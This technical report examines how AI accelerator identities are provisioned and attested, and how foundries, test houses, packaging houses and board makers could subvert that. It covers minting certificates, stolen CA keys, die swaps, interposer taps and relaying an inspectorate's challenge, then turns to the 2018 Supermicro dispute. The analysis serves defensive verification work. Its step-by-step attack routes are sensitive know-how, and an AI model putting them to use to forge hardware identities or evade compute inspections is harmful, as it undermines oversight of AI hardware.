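Rahman, Forte and colleagues (2014), in *CSST*, propose a way to prevent false scrap reports. They point out that many locking schemes require the factory to unlock chips before testing them. The factory can then pretend that its yield is low and ask for more keys. Under CSST, chips stay locked during testing, and only the designer can interpret the results:

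1. Each die generates a random number, stores it and outputs it encrypted under the designer's public key. The die also uses the number to scramble its test results.
2. The foundry sends the designer the ECIDs, encrypted numbers and scrambled results for the whole batch.
3. The designer decrypts each number, works out what a good die would have output and tells the foundry which dies to package.
4. For the second test, after packaging, the designer supplies another random number that changes the scrambling. The packaging house can't reuse results from the first test.
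5. The designer sends a different unlocking key for each chip that passes.

An operator can still make a good die look bad, but then gets no key for it, so the chip stays locked. The designer can also limit the number of keys it sends. An earlier version of the scheme made the factory wait for a message from the designer for every die, which would have slowed testing badly, whereas CSST handles chips in batches.

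The scheme depends on the foundry building the random number generator and the locks as designed, and on the locks resisting attack, which those in earlier schemes often failed to do. CSST also controls whether a chip works, not whether it has a valid identity. A designer could apply the same principle to identities by having the CA certify only chips whose scrambled results the designer has checked.

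### Trusting an HSM on the test floor

Ray, Deb Nath and colleagues (2021), in *The Curious Case of Trusted IC Provisioning in Untrusted Testing Facilities*, argue that test houses working with dishonest foundries can attack provisioning in ways that existing threat models omit. They find that neither authenticating the chip nor obfuscating its design adequately protects provisioning. With the OpenTitan wafer secret, for example, authentication could fail because one dishonest company might give the other what it needs to impersonate a chip. *PROTECTS*, a 2023 proposal, also treats both the foundry and the test house as untrustworthy and says that existing provisioning methods don't scale to those conditions.

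Ray also worked on CITADEL, which nevertheless relies on a trusted HSM in the factory. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* compares this HSM to a cash machine, which an attacker may destroy but can't corrupt. The comparison is reasonable for keys stored inside the HSM. But an HSM could accept a laptop's public key if it arrived with a correct tag, just as a cash machine pays anyone with the right card and PIN.

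CITADEL tries to close this gap by requiring the chip to be inside the HSM throughout registration. This might work for a packaged chip, but it is hard to see how it would work at wafer sort, where the die is still part of a wafer under the tester's probes.

The designs differ in whether they need an HSM at the factory and in what else they take for granted.

| Design | HSM on the test floor | Other main assumption |
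|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's factory provisioning for Tegra | Not needed; the OEM's HSM stays at a secure site | Nobody has extracted or leaked the shared key |
| OpenTitan | Needed, and the only trusted component besides the chip | The foundry and the OSAT don't collude |
| Caliptra's flow, as CHIPS Alliance describes it | An HSM checks and signs requests that the tester forwards | The checksum key in the layout stays secret |
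| CITADEL | Needed; an attacker can destroy it but not corrupt it | The foundry hasn't altered the registration circuits |
| CSST, by Rahman and colleagues | Not needed; the designer keeps the private key | The locks work, and the foundry built them as designed |

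## Does keeping certificate signing away from the factory stop it minting identities?

A designer who doesn't trust the test floor can keep the certificate authority's (CA's) signing key at another site. Each chip then makes its own key pair, the factory passes the public key to the CA, and the CA sends back a certificate. If every part works as designed, the factory can't clone a chip, because the private key never leaves it, and can't sign certificates for keys of its own, because it doesn't have the signing key.

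The factory can still ask the certificate authority (CA) to sign identities it has minted. *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys* (Richardson, 2025) lists three ways a CA can fail. Somebody can steal its private key, the owner can lose access to that key, or somebody can get the CA to sign a certificate it shouldn't. Moving the CA away from the factory mainly prevents theft. Richardson's example of wrongful signing is the 2011 attack on Comodo, a company that certifies websites. The attacker used an account at one of Comodo's partners to obtain nine certificates, some of them for Google and Yahoo addresses, without stealing a signing key.

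A dishonest chip factory is in much the same position as that partner's account. The CA expects a steady stream of requests from the factory, so the CA needs a way to tell 4471's request from one that somebody wrote on a laptop.

### What the CA can check

Every certificate signing request (CSR) includes a signature made with the private key that matches the public key in the request. This stops people from getting certificates for keys they don't have. But a laptop can also generate a key pair and sign a request, so the signature is not evidence that the request came from a real chip.

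Caliptra addresses this with a keyed checksum, or HMAC. An HMAC turns a message *m* and a secret key *k* into a short tag, and nobody without *k* should be able to compute the right tag for a new message. During manufacture, 4471's start-up code writes two requests, one for each signature scheme, and signs each with the matching private key. It packs both into one message and computes a 64-byte tag over it, as CHIPS Alliance describes. The tester passes the message and tag to the HSM, which recomputes the tag with its own copy of *k*. If the tester has replaced the public key or altered anything else in the message, the tags differ and the HSM should refuse to sign.

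The check depends on keeping *k* secret. CHIPS Alliance tells designers to build *k* into the circuits and to change it "for each project", which implies that all chips of one design share it. A chip loads *k* only in its manufacturing state, so software on a finished accelerator can't use it, but the wires that encode it are still in the silicon. The HSM needs *k* too, because an HMAC uses the same key to make a tag and to check it. If five factories enroll the same design, each with its own HSM, there are five more copies of *k*.

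To enroll a laptop as a chip, an attacker needs *k* and a way to get the request to the HSM:

| Party | Access to *k* | Access to the HSM |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Generates it | Usually controls the CA |
| Foundry | Can read it from the masks | Only if it also tests the chips or has an accomplice there |
| Test house | None from its normal work | Forwards requests every day |
| HSM administrator | May load it into the HSM | Yes |
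| Someone who takes a chip apart | Can read it from the wiring | Needs an accomplice |

A test operator therefore needs an accomplice, but only once, because a leaked *k* works at every factory and for every later chip of that design. An accelerator can stay in production longer than CHIPS Alliance expects a secret in the circuits to stay secret, and the designer can change *k* only by changing the masks.

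A tester who could feed one real chip a different seed at each start would also get a different valid request each time, because the tag covers whatever public key the chip derives from its seed. CHIPS Alliance requires designers to take the seed directly from the fuses and leave no debug path for injecting another, but it again relies on the designer's own statement that they have done so. The resulting identities would be harder to use than identities made on a laptop. To answer a challenge, the attacker would need either a chip that accepts the same seed again or the shared obfuscation key to compute the private key from that seed.

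Other designs give the CA different evidence. In Intel's flow, the CA relies on the signed list of public keys that Chowdhury and colleagues describe. *Use of Remote Attestation with Certification Signing Requests* (Ounsworth, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard CSR field for claims about the device that made the request, such as that its private key is inside an HSM. This suits a device that already has an identity the CA trusts, but a new die has none, so its claims would have to rely on a shared key like *k* or on a secret that was put in it earlier, as happens at wafer sort with OpenTitan.

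Richardson also describes a method in which the CA needs no data from the device factory. The chip supplier puts a secret seed into each chip and sends the device maker a copy, often by courier. The chip and the maker each compute the same key pair from the seed, and the maker can do this on an offline computer in another country. The maker then certifies the public key and destroys its copy of the private key. A factory that only assembles devices can't enroll a laptop this way, because the CA signs only keys that the maker has computed itself.

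That arrangement works well for a company that buys finished chips and builds them into other products. It does less for an AI accelerator, because the seeds would probably be written by the same test house the designer was worried about. The maker would also briefly hold everything it needs to clone every chip.

### NVIDIA's certificate authorities for each factory

Keeping the CA away from the factory slows production. When a chip generates its own key, nobody can prepare the certificate in advance, and Richardson reports that production managers worry about the assembly line having to wait for the CA. If the CA's key is fully offline, a signature can take days or even months, and staff may build workarounds. Many companies compromise by keeping the root CA offline and letting an intermediate CA sign at any time.

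NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026) describes the certificate chain for the TPMs in its switch trays. Each manufacturing facility has its own "provisioning facility" CA, which sits below the root and the headquarters intermediate CA and certifies devices directly. NVIDIA doesn't say where these CAs are located. They could be HSMs inside the factories or servers at headquarters that each handle one factory's requests. In either case, a facility's CA can issue a valid device certificate without a new signature from the CAs above it.

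How much an attacker gains by compromising such a site depends on whether they can copy the CA's key. If the key stays inside an HSM, the attacker can obtain false certificates only while they can send it requests, and the HSM may log each one. With a copy of the key, they can sign any number of certificates on their own computer, long after leaving the factory, without needing a die, a seed or anything like Caliptra's *k*.

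A stolen CA key also lets a thief impersonate a particular device. Richardson points out that the thief can sign a certificate that binds an existing identity to a key of the thief's choice. A certificate could carry 4471's serial number and a laptop's public key, without anyone extracting anything from 4471. A verifier would detect this only if it compared the public key with the one in the enrollment record.

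NVIDIA divides its certificates into branches, which should limit what someone could forge with a stolen signing key. TPMs and Vera Rubin switch trays have separate headquarters intermediate CAs. Under the switch-tray CA, NVIDIA publishes four more intermediates, numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17, but doesn't give their locations. A verifier that checks for the expected branch would reject a GPU certificate signed by a switch-tray CA, but one that only checks whether the chain ends at the right root might accept it.

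The TPM also offers a check that Caliptra's design lacks. Its manufacturer certifies a second key, the endorsement key, which can only decrypt. Before signing a certificate, a CA can encrypt a random number with the public half of this key and ask the TPM to return the number. A correct reply shows that a genuine TPM took part, so an attacker would need a real TPM for each false identity. TPMs are cheap, but the check would stop someone with only a laptop. NVIDIA doesn't mention whether its facilities run this check before they sign. An attacker with a copy of the facility's key could skip the check.

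None of this covers a GPU's own key, because the GPUs are in separate trays from the switches. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists the parts of a GB200 switch tray that produce attestations: the TPM, and the small security chips attached to the management controller, a programmable chip, the host processor's firmware and the two switch chips.

### What revocation can repair

Suppose a facility's CA has certified 200,000 genuine devices, and an attacker has obtained another 500 certificates from it. If the attacker got them by sending requests to the HSM, and the HSM's log is intact, the maker can compare the log with the enrollment record, find the 500 extra certificates and revoke them.

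If the attacker copied the signing key, the maker can't know how many false certificates exist, so it has to revoke the facility's CA. This also invalidates the certificates of all 200,000 genuine devices. Giving each factory its own CA limits how many genuine devices lose their certificates. If ten factories of that size shared a CA, the maker would have to invalidate two million certificates.

Replacing the chips' certificates would be difficult. CHIPS Alliance calls Caliptra's device certificate non-renewable and recommends storing its signature in fuses, which nobody can rewrite. The chips' keys would still be sound, so the maker could certify the same public keys under a new CA and publish the new certificates online, but every verifier would then have to fetch them. Waiting for the false certificates to expire would not help, because Caliptra's format sets the expiry date at the end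 of the year 9999.

Verifiers can look up whether a certificate is still valid. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes an online service that reports the status of its device identity certificates, and CHIPS Alliance recommends that Caliptra vendors run one. Such a service can block the 500 certificates in the example once the maker identifies them. It helps against a stolen key only if it also rejects certificates that the maker has no record of issuing.

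Richardson notes that a thief who has the CA's key can also revoke genuine identities in systems where the CA publishes signed lists of revoked certificates. An operator's real accelerators could then fail inspection while the thief's fake ones pass.

### Randomness added after delivery

A buyer who suspects that someone copied secrets in the factory can give the chip a new one. Caliptra has 256 bits of fuses for what CHIPS Alliance calls field entropy, which is random data that the owner writes after delivery. At each start, the chip computes a secret *s* from its UDS and derives the device identity key from it. It then computes a second secret *s*′ from *s* and the field entropy *e*. Leaving out a fixed label that CHIPS Alliance adds to the calculation, the formula is:

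*s*′ = HMAC(*s*, *e*)

The chip derives another key pair, the LDevID (local device identity), from *s*′. The device identity key signs a certificate for the LDevID, and the LDevID signs certificates for the keys tied to the chip's firmware.

A tester who copied 4471's UDS and can also do the chip's calculations can compute *s* and the device identity key, but needs *e* to compute *s*′. If the owner filled all the fuses with random bits, *e* has 2<sup>256</sup> possible values. The CHIPS Alliance fuse map divides the field into four parts of 64 bits, and an owner may fill only some of them. With one part filled, a server testing 100,000 values a second would need about 6 million years to try them all, though a government with a very large number of machines might be able to do it. If the owner leaves every fuse blank, the tester can compute the LDevID as easily as the device identity key.

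This protects only a verifier that has recorded 4471's LDevID. The thief can make up a different *e*, compute an LDevID from it and sign that LDevID's certificate with the stolen device identity key. Anyone who checks only that the certificates lead back to the maker's root will accept the result. CHIPS Alliance therefore tells owners to register the LDevID when the chip arrives, and afterwards to reject any other LDevID signed with the device identity key. Caliptra has no general service for revoking LDevID certificates, so CHIPS Alliance suggests that owners keep a list of the certificates they accept.

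The weak point is registration. When the owner first asks 4471 for its LDevID, the cryptographic evidence is a signature by the device identity key, which the thief also has. CHIPS Alliance assumes that the thief can't fully impersonate the chip inside the owner's building, and warns owners to use other evidence as well. For example, a technician could connect the new machine directly by cable and register it before it joins a network, so that a remote thief couldn't answer in its place.

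The cable doesn't help if the identity was already false when the machine arrived. A component on the board that answers with a minted key can accept the owner's random data, derive a consistent LDevID and sign a certificate for it. Every later check against the owner's register will succeed, because the register contains the false identity.

Field entropy also doesn't protect against someone who reads the fuses after the owner has filled them. CHIPS Alliance says this could happen when a chip is sent back for repair. If the first owner has used up all the fuses, a second-hand buyer can't add a secret of their own.

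### The operator's own certificate

A registered LDevID protects the owner from an old copy of the UDS. If the owner also issues its own certificate for the LDevID key, as the Open Compute Project draft proposes, the owner is protected even if someone later steals the maker's signing key. The thief could make new devices look genuine to other people, but not to the owner's verifiers unless the owner enrolled those devices.

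Like the factory's CA, the operator's CA needs to know that a request came from a real chip. In SPDM, a common protocol for talking to hardware components, a device can already send a certificate signing request (CSR) on demand. But it signs the CSR only with the key it wants certified, which a laptop could also do. The Open Compute Project draft puts the CSR inside a second message, along with a fresh 32-byte random number from the operator. The device signs this message with an attestation key that already has a certificate.

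This is better evidence than Caliptra's shared *k*, because the key behind the wrapper belongs to one device. But at first enrollment the wrapper normally depends on the maker's certificate. An identity minted by a dishonest factory has a valid certificate from the maker and can sign the wrapper. The operator's CA will then certify the fake, and revoking the factory's CA later won't make the operator's verifiers reject it. The operator has to find the fake in its own records and withdraw the certificate its CA issued. The draft does not cover revocation, and its section on installing certificates is unfinished.

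The draft allows the operator to use other evidence at enrollment. An operator could compare serial numbers with the maker's shipping list, or run a demanding workload on each new machine. The workload would expose a board with a false identity and no accelerator, but not a genuine die from an extra wafer.

Whether a buyer can install its own certificate also depends on the product. BlueField-3 has extra slots for customers' certificate chains, according to NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates*. The external security chips in the switch trays accept only NVIDIA's chains, so their buyers depend on NVIDIA's CAs for as long as they use the equipment.

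An inspectorate that distrusts the operator could try to take the owner's place. The Open Compute Project draft lets several parties certify the same device, such as a data-centre operator and a tenant renting the machine. An inspector could write the field entropy at the port of entry, keep the value secret and issue the inspectorate's own certificate for the LDevID. The inspector would need to choose the value, because an operator who knew it and had bought a copy of the UDS from someone in the factory could compute *s*′ and clone its own chip. Even if the inspector chose the value, the operator would keep the hardware for years and could try to read the fuses in a laboratory.

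## Can a packaging house swap or tamper with dies?

A device certificate covers a key in one die, but a packaging house joins many dies to make a large AI accelerator. If it joined the die holding 4471's key to parts the designer never approved, the key would still be genuine and the certificate would still be valid.

### What is inside the package

In 2.5D packaging, compute dies and stacks of memory sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of fine wiring. Tiny solder bumps connect each die to the interposer, whose wires run from one die to the next and down towards the circuit board. The short distances let the processor read its memory much faster than it could across a board.

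NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has about a hundred dies, most of them memory. The table combines descriptions from NVIDIA, the research firm SemiAnalysis and HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026), which inferred the number of I/O chiplets (small dies for input and output) from photographs.

| Part | Number | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Compute die | 2 | Calculation; about 800 mm² each, joined by a fast link |
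| I/O chiplet | Apparently 2 | Connections to the host computer, its processor and other GPUs |
| HBM4 memory stack | 8, each with 12 memory dies | 288 GB of memory in total |

The root of trust is the circuitry that checks the first firmware and anchors the GPU's identity. In the H100, it is on the only compute die. An answer in NVIDIA's forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller* places the security processors on the H100 chip. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes one of them as the internal root of trust in both the H100's generation and the next, Blackwell. It doesn't specify which die does this job in a Blackwell GPU with two compute dies, and NVIDIA's description of Rubin doesn't either. If Rubin's two compute dies are identical, as HWCooling thinks likely, both contain the circuitry, and a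 later manufacturing step has to determine which one the GPU uses.

AMD (2024) calls the central chiplet in its designs the "anchor" and makes it the root of trust for the whole package. An MI350 GPU has eight compute dies stacked on two I/O dies, plus eight memory stacks. AMD doesn't say which MI350 die is the anchor, but its description of the architecture puts "system infrastructure" in the I/O dies, so one of those is the most likely candidate.

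### Swapping a compute die

Suppose 4471 is a GPU with two compute dies, A and B, and its identity key is in die A. The packaging house replaces B with another die, C. C needs the same design as B to fit the bumps and the link, but it could come from an extra wafer that the designer doesn't know about.

When the inspectorate sends its random number, die A signs it and returns the usual certificates. The attestation would normally pass, because the key is still in A and C runs the same firmware that B would have run.

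The designer could prevent this by having A read its neighbour's ECID and include it in the signed report, so that the verifier can compare it with the packaging records. It isn't clear that NVIDIA does this. According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, the contents of a Blackwell attestation have the same structure as in the H100's generation, whose GPUs have only one compute die each. This suggests that the second die has no entry of its own, although the GPU might still check it at start-up without reporting the result.

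The attacker gains die B, a working die that no certificate covers. The attacker can't use B to answer a challenge, but could package it again and train models on it. A thousand GPUs of this kind have 1,000 device certificates and 2,000 compute dies, so an inspectorate that counts certificates has evidence about only half of the dies. In an MI350 with one anchor, a certificate would cover one of the ten compute and I/O dies.

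Replacing die A is riskier if it already has its secret, because the new die would have a different identity or none. If the factory writes the secret at final test instead, the replacement gets a genuine certificate at that step.

### Using a die from scrap

The packaging house could easily take a replacement for B from the scrap bin. A compute die that failed wafer sort might still start up and run the firmware. The attestation would then pass, because A signs it and A is sound.

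Good accelerators have dead circuits too, so dead circuits alone don't prove fraud. HWCooling counts 124 processing blocks on each Rubin compute die in NVIDIA's diagram, or 248 in the GPU, of which NVIDIA uses 224. AMD keeps four of the 36 compute units on each MI350 compute die in reserve, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD announces MI350X and MI355X AI GPUs*. A report on keys and firmware might not reveal that a die has more defects than the designer allows, but a demanding workload would, because a GPU with too few working blocks runs slowly.

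A scrapped die could also take A's place. In Intel's flow, that die might already have a certificate, in which case it would pass attestation unless somebody had revoked the certificate.

### An added die or an altered interposer

A packaging house could add a small die, install a memory stack with altered logic, or change the interposer so that it copies signals elsewhere. A foundry could hide a similar circuit inside a compute die. These changes need not affect A's key or firmware, so the attestation would still pass.

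The attacker wouldn't normally learn the key this way, because A uses it internally and never sends it across the interposer. A tap could, however, read a customer's data or an AI model's weights as they pass between processor and memory, because the H100 doesn't encrypt its on-package memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says that NVIDIA's confidential mode should withstand probes on external connections, but it excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", which presumably include rebuilding the package.

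An altered interposer could expose the identity key if the factory injects the UDS from outside, unencrypted, after packaging. The secret would then cross the package's wiring on its way to A, and a tap in the interposer could copy it. The attacker would also need to add a circuit to store the copy or send it out, since an ordinary interposer contains only wires.

The interposer could also reroute the inspectorate's challenge to a small genuine die with a valid certificate, so the attestation would pass while uncertified compute dies beside it trained a model. A customer who sends encrypted work is better protected than an inspectorate that sends only a challenge, because NVIDIA's driver sets up a shared session key with the GPU's firmware before it sends any data.

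### Giving each die its own identity

A designer could give every die a key and make die A challenge its neighbours before it signs anything. AMD says that individual chiplets can handle identification and attestation alongside the anchor. Die C in GPU 4471 would then need its own certificate. Even with one, it should fail if the verifier has a list of which dies belong in which package, but a verifier without that list would accept any certified die.

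Companies that sell dies to one another may not want to reveal the secrets behind these checks. *SAFE-SiP* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) proposes multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. The parties learn whether a die's signature is correct but not the signature itself. *AuthenTree* (2025), by the same researchers, spreads the work over several dies so that no single die has to be trusted with the whole check. NVIDIA designs both compute dies in its own GPUs, so an ordinary certificate for each would probably be enough. The secrecy is more useful for parts from other firms, such as memory.

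### InterPUF

*InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) goes further and ties each die to the interposer beneath it. The interposer contains a grid of switches. A controller sends signals along two matching routes at the same time and records which arrives first. Manufacturing variations determine the result, so the wiring works as a PUF.

For a 16-by-16 grid, they expect 320 to 640 races, of which about 60 to 80% give a stable result. They want 256 stable bits, which the low end of those ranges, at 192, would not supply. A hash of the stable bits is the interposer's fingerprint *R*. During enrollment, each die combines *R* with its identifier *i* and a secret *s*. Leaving out a fixed label, the calculation is:

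*G* = SHA-256(*i*, *s*, *R*)

The interposer stores *G*. When the GPU later checks a die, the die and the interposer repeat the calculation by multi-party computation and compare the result with *G*. Die C fails because it doesn't have B's secret. Die B would also fail on another interposer, which would have a different *R*.

The interposer can also check its own wiring. The controller speeds up the slower of two matching routes, one switch at a time, until the signal on that route arrives first. A tap or detour adds delay, so an altered route needs an unusual number of switch changes.

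Tashdid and colleagues tested InterPUF only in simulation, with five virtual chips. Repeated readings of the same bit agreed 98.2% of the time, and different chips disagreed on 46% of bits, where 50% is ideal. A machine-learning program trained on 8,000 responses predicted new ones no better than chance. But if each of 256 bits were right 98.2% of the time, all 256 would be right in only about 1% of attempts, and a single wrong bit changes the whole hash. The design therefore relies heavily on repeating the races and discarding unstable bits.

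In a 14-nanometre process, the added circuitry takes up only 0.0078 mm² for one die and 0.25 mm² for 32, compared with 5.11 mm² for an earlier scheme called SECT-HI. The advertised time of tens of nanoseconds excludes the joint calculation, which takes 5 to 30 microseconds per die, but this delay is still negligible when a GPU starts.

The larger obstacle is that most interposers have fixed wires, and switchable ones are still a research topic. Enrollment also takes place on the packaging house's test equipment, where an HSM signs the records, and the design assumes that this step is trustworthy. If the packaging house fits die C before enrollment, the equipment could bind C to the interposer as if it were the correct die, unless someone checks C's own identity first.

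### Electrical fingerprints

*ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) looks for tampering through the power supply that the dies share. Circuits on one trusted die draw current at a series of frequencies, and sensors on the same die measure how the voltage responds. The response depends on everything connected to the supply, including idle circuits on other dies and the wires in the interposer. A response that differs from a stored reference suggests that somebody has changed the hardware.

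The researchers tried this on an AMD chip with three dies whose circuits the user can reconfigure. With 1,000 measurements of each version, they could use the sensors to distinguish a design using 133 interposer wires from one using 129. With 500 of each, they could distinguish a clean encryption circuit on the neighbouring die from one with a key-leaking Trojan. The method doesn't need the Trojan to be active. A second set of measurements from the clean circuit matched the first.

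These measurements are real, unlike InterPUF's, but Monfared and colleagues emulated the tampering by reconfiguring the chip instead of replacing a die or cutting into an interposer. They also had a reference measurement from before each change. The buyer of 4471 has none, because the GPU's dies don't share a power supply until the packaging house joins them. A reference from another GPU would include that GPU's own manufacturing variations, which could hide a small change.

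### X-rays, ultrasound and teardowns

Chip factories already use X-rays and ultrasound to find bad solder joints and gaps between layers. An inspector could use the same methods to look for an extra die without opening the package. Neither method would distinguish B from C, since the same masks produced both. There seem to be no public figures for the cost or success rate of either method in finding a tampered accelerator.

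Opening the package reveals much more. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) identifies the two compute dies, eight SK hynix memory stacks and TSMC packaging technology in a GPU taken from a server. But a teardown, like imaging a single die, can cover only a sample. The *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (2023) predicts that the need to open packages will rule out physical inspection even at moderate volumes.

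### How hard would it be to do this unnoticed?

Putting die C in die B's place takes no unusual skill, because the assembly machine aligns both equally accurately. Adding a die or a tap is much harder, because it requires a new or modified interposer, and the finished GPU still has to pass its tests at full speed. Even legitimate designs can be hard to package. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra reportedly sticking to a dual-die design* relays Taiwanese reports that a planned four-die package bent so much that the compute dies couldn't keep proper contact with the layer below.

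Test data could expose a simple swap. Conference slides on AMD-style processors, *Enabling Heterogenous Integration Through Chiplet Architectures* (2024), describe choosing dies for a package by their test grades. A designer who has such data for each die can compare it with the finished GPU's speed and power use. One mismatch might look like measurement error, but thousands would be hard to explain. Yield losses make large-scale fraud harder still, since some altered packages would fail and each failure could waste two large compute dies and eight memory stacks.

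The comparison offers little protection if one company does all the testing and packaging, as TSMC could for some products. But TSMC would have less reason to swap dies because, as a foundry, it can make extra wafers instead.

The two market cases closest to these attacks involve obtaining restricted parts, not forging identities. The forum thread *Hei, where did you learn that trick Faraday?* repeats an analyst firm's allegation that a packaging company joined Samsung memory stacks to a cheap logic die so that the stacks could enter China legally. The analysts suspect the company used weak solder to make the memory easy to remove. If that is true, a packaging house could presumably make an identity die easy to remove as well.

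In the other case, SemiWiki reports an analyst's estimate that Huawei obtained about 2.9 million dies through the company Sophgo. Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator combines two dies in one package. A buyer who mainly wants computing power gets far more of it by diverting whole wafers than by swapping dies one package at a time.

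## What can a server board maker change, and what does the Supermicro dispute show?

Chip 4471 normally has its key before a board maker mounts it on a circuit board. The board maker connects the chip's power and data lines and loads firmware into the memory chips around it. A server assembler, often the same company, adds host processors, network cards and cooling. Most servers also get a baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate computer that lets administrators control the machine remotely even when its main processor is off. Some boards carry security chips with their own keys. In Intel's process, the board factory may write the accelerator's certificate.

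The board maker therefore controls almost everything that goes into or out of 4471, but not the key inside it.

### Keys on the board and keys in the accelerator

NVIDIA's attestation documents distinguish a root of trust inside a device from one external to it. The table lists the parts of a GB200 switch tray, with a network chip and an H100 for comparison.

| Part | Where its key is | What its signed report covers |
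|---|---|---|
| BMC | Separate security chip | BMC firmware |
| Programmable chip (FPGA) | Separate security chip | The chip's configuration |
| Host processor | Separate security chip, plus a TPM | Startup firmware; the TPM covers the bootloaders and some startup settings |
| Two switch chips | A separate security chip for each | Switch firmware |
| ConnectX-9 network chip | Inside the chip | Its own firmware |
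| H100 | Inside the GPU | GPU firmware and driver |

According to NVIDIA, only the part that signs a report can access the key. For a switch chip, that part is the security chip next to it. Each component with an external root of trust has two flash memories for its firmware, and the security chip reports on the contents of both. The signature is therefore direct evidence about the memories but only indirect evidence about the switch chip. If a board maker put a different switch chip beside a genuine security chip, the report could look the same as long as the memories held approved firmware.

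A board maker can move an external security chip to another board with ordinary soldering equipment. An H100's identity key is inside the GPU, so the identity moves only with the GPU unless somebody extracts the key. On H100 boards that have an external security chip, removing that chip would eliminate one check on the GPU's firmware but leave the identity key in place.

NVIDIA accepts only its own certificates for the security chips in its switch trays, so a board maker can't substitute a chip of its own unless an NVIDIA certificate authority certifies it.

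### Relaying, blocking and altering a challenge

In a switch tray, the BMC collects the signed reports and passes them on, so an outside verifier who uses this route communicates only with the BMC. For an H100, according to a user's account in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, software on the host requests a report from the driver, which requests it from a controller on the GPU. In both cases the challenge passes through equipment that the board maker built and the operator runs.

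That equipment can block the inspectorate's random number *n* or the answer to it. The inspectorate then learns nothing about 4471, though it can treat the lack of an answer as a failure. If the equipment alters the answer, the signature no longer matches.

Relaying is more useful to a cheat. Suppose the server in Oslo contains no accelerator, and 4471 is in another country. The board in Oslo forwards *n* over the internet, 4471 signs it, and the board returns a genuine attestation, without anyone copying a key or forging a certificate. The detour adds a delay, but an ordinary certificate check doesn't measure it.

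Intel recommends checking the host processor's protected environment along with the GPU, because checking the GPU alone is not a complete solution for confidential computing. Checking both makes relaying harder if the host software has to pass its own check. But two valid reports don't by themselves prove that the two chips are on the same board.

The verifier must also choose *n* itself. In one interface to NVIDIA's switch trays, *n* is optional, and the BMC generates it if the verifier doesn't. A dishonest BMC could then return an old report, made before somebody altered the firmware.

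Much of the data a server reports is unsigned. A BMC monitors temperatures and fans, for example, and altered firmware could report false readings. An inspectorate that used heat or power data to judge whether 4471 was training a model would have to trust the board maker and the operator.

The board also supplies 4471's power, so a board maker is well placed to try a voltage attack like those that exposed secrets in the Tegra X2 and in AMD processors. It would have to defeat any protection 4471 has against voltage faults, and repeat the attack on every chip it wanted to clone. Without 4471's key, or a CA key to create a new identity, the board maker can only relay messages to and from the real chip.

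### Bloomberg's 2018 report

The best-known accusation against a server board's supply chain concerns Supermicro, a Californian server company. On 4 October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had put chips about the size of a grain of rice on Supermicro motherboards made in China. According to Fox Business' *Chinese spying microchips found in Apple, Amazon computers*, Bloomberg alleged that operatives had bribed or bluffed officials at subcontracting factories into changing the board designs. The chips supposedly opened a way into the networks of nearly 30 companies. Bloomberg wrote that Amazon and Apple had both found the chips in 2015, Amazon while considering buying Elemental, a video company.

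The article drew on 17 anonymous sources. Michael Riley, one of its two reporters, said in an NPR interview that they included people in American intelligence and law enforcement, and people inside the companies where the chips had turned up (Central Florida Public Media, *'Bloomberg' Reporter Outlines How Chinese Microchips Infiltrated Nearly 30 U.S. Companies*, 2018). He said that having sources from so many places gave the reporters confidence in the story.

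The companies' denials were unusually specific. Apple (2018) said it had never found a malicious chip in any server, had never contacted the FBI about one, and was under no gag order. It also said that about 2,000 servers held data from one of its services, not the 7,000 Bloomberg had reported. Apple guessed that the reporters had confused their story with a 2016 incident, in which it found an infected driver on a single Supermicro server in a laboratory.

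Amazon's cloud business replied in *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article* that Amazon had commissioned only one outside security review of Elemental before the purchase, and that it identified no problem with altered hardware. It added that Bloomberg had admitted never seeing that review. Supermicro said that it had found no such chips either and that no customer had reported any. In a statement printed by Fortune (2018), it added that nearly all server companies use the same contract manufacturers. Supermicro meant this as a defence, but it also means that a corrupt contractor could alter other companies' boards.

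Within days, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and then the US Department of Homeland Security said they had no reason to doubt the companies' denials, according to CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story*. That is weaker than saying they had investigated and found nothing. But by December, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), had seen no evidence for the story, and no other reporters had corroborated it, Business Insider reported.

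### The audit and the follow-up

Supermicro's shares fell 40% after Bloomberg's article, according to *AWS, Apple, Supermicro Attack Bloomberg’s Spy Chip Report* (Sverdlik, 2018). The company hired an outside investigations firm. On 11 December, Supermicro (2018) told customers that the firm had tested a representative sample of motherboards, including the type Bloomberg had depicted and boards bought by companies in the story, and had found no malicious hardware.

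Fortune noted that Supermicro published neither the audit report nor the firm's name. A person familiar with the work told Reuters that the firm was Nardello & Co. (Menn, 2018, *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*). The audit is decent evidence against a change to every board of a given type, but weaker evidence against an attack on selected customers. If spies had altered one board in a thousand, a random sample of 100 boards would have included none of the altered boards about 90% of the time.

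On 12 February 2021, Bloomberg published a longer article on the subject that covered a longer history. It reported that in 2010 the Defense Department found thousands of its computers sending military network data to China. Data Center Dynamics describes the cause as secret chips on Supermicro motherboards, but Vumetric (2021) describes it as code hidden in the chips that handle startup. If Vumetric is right, the attackers altered firmware and didn't need to add a component. The next incident in the article also wouldn't have needed an added chip. In 2014, Intel discovered that a Chinese hacking group had entered its network through a server that fetched malware from a supplier's update site.

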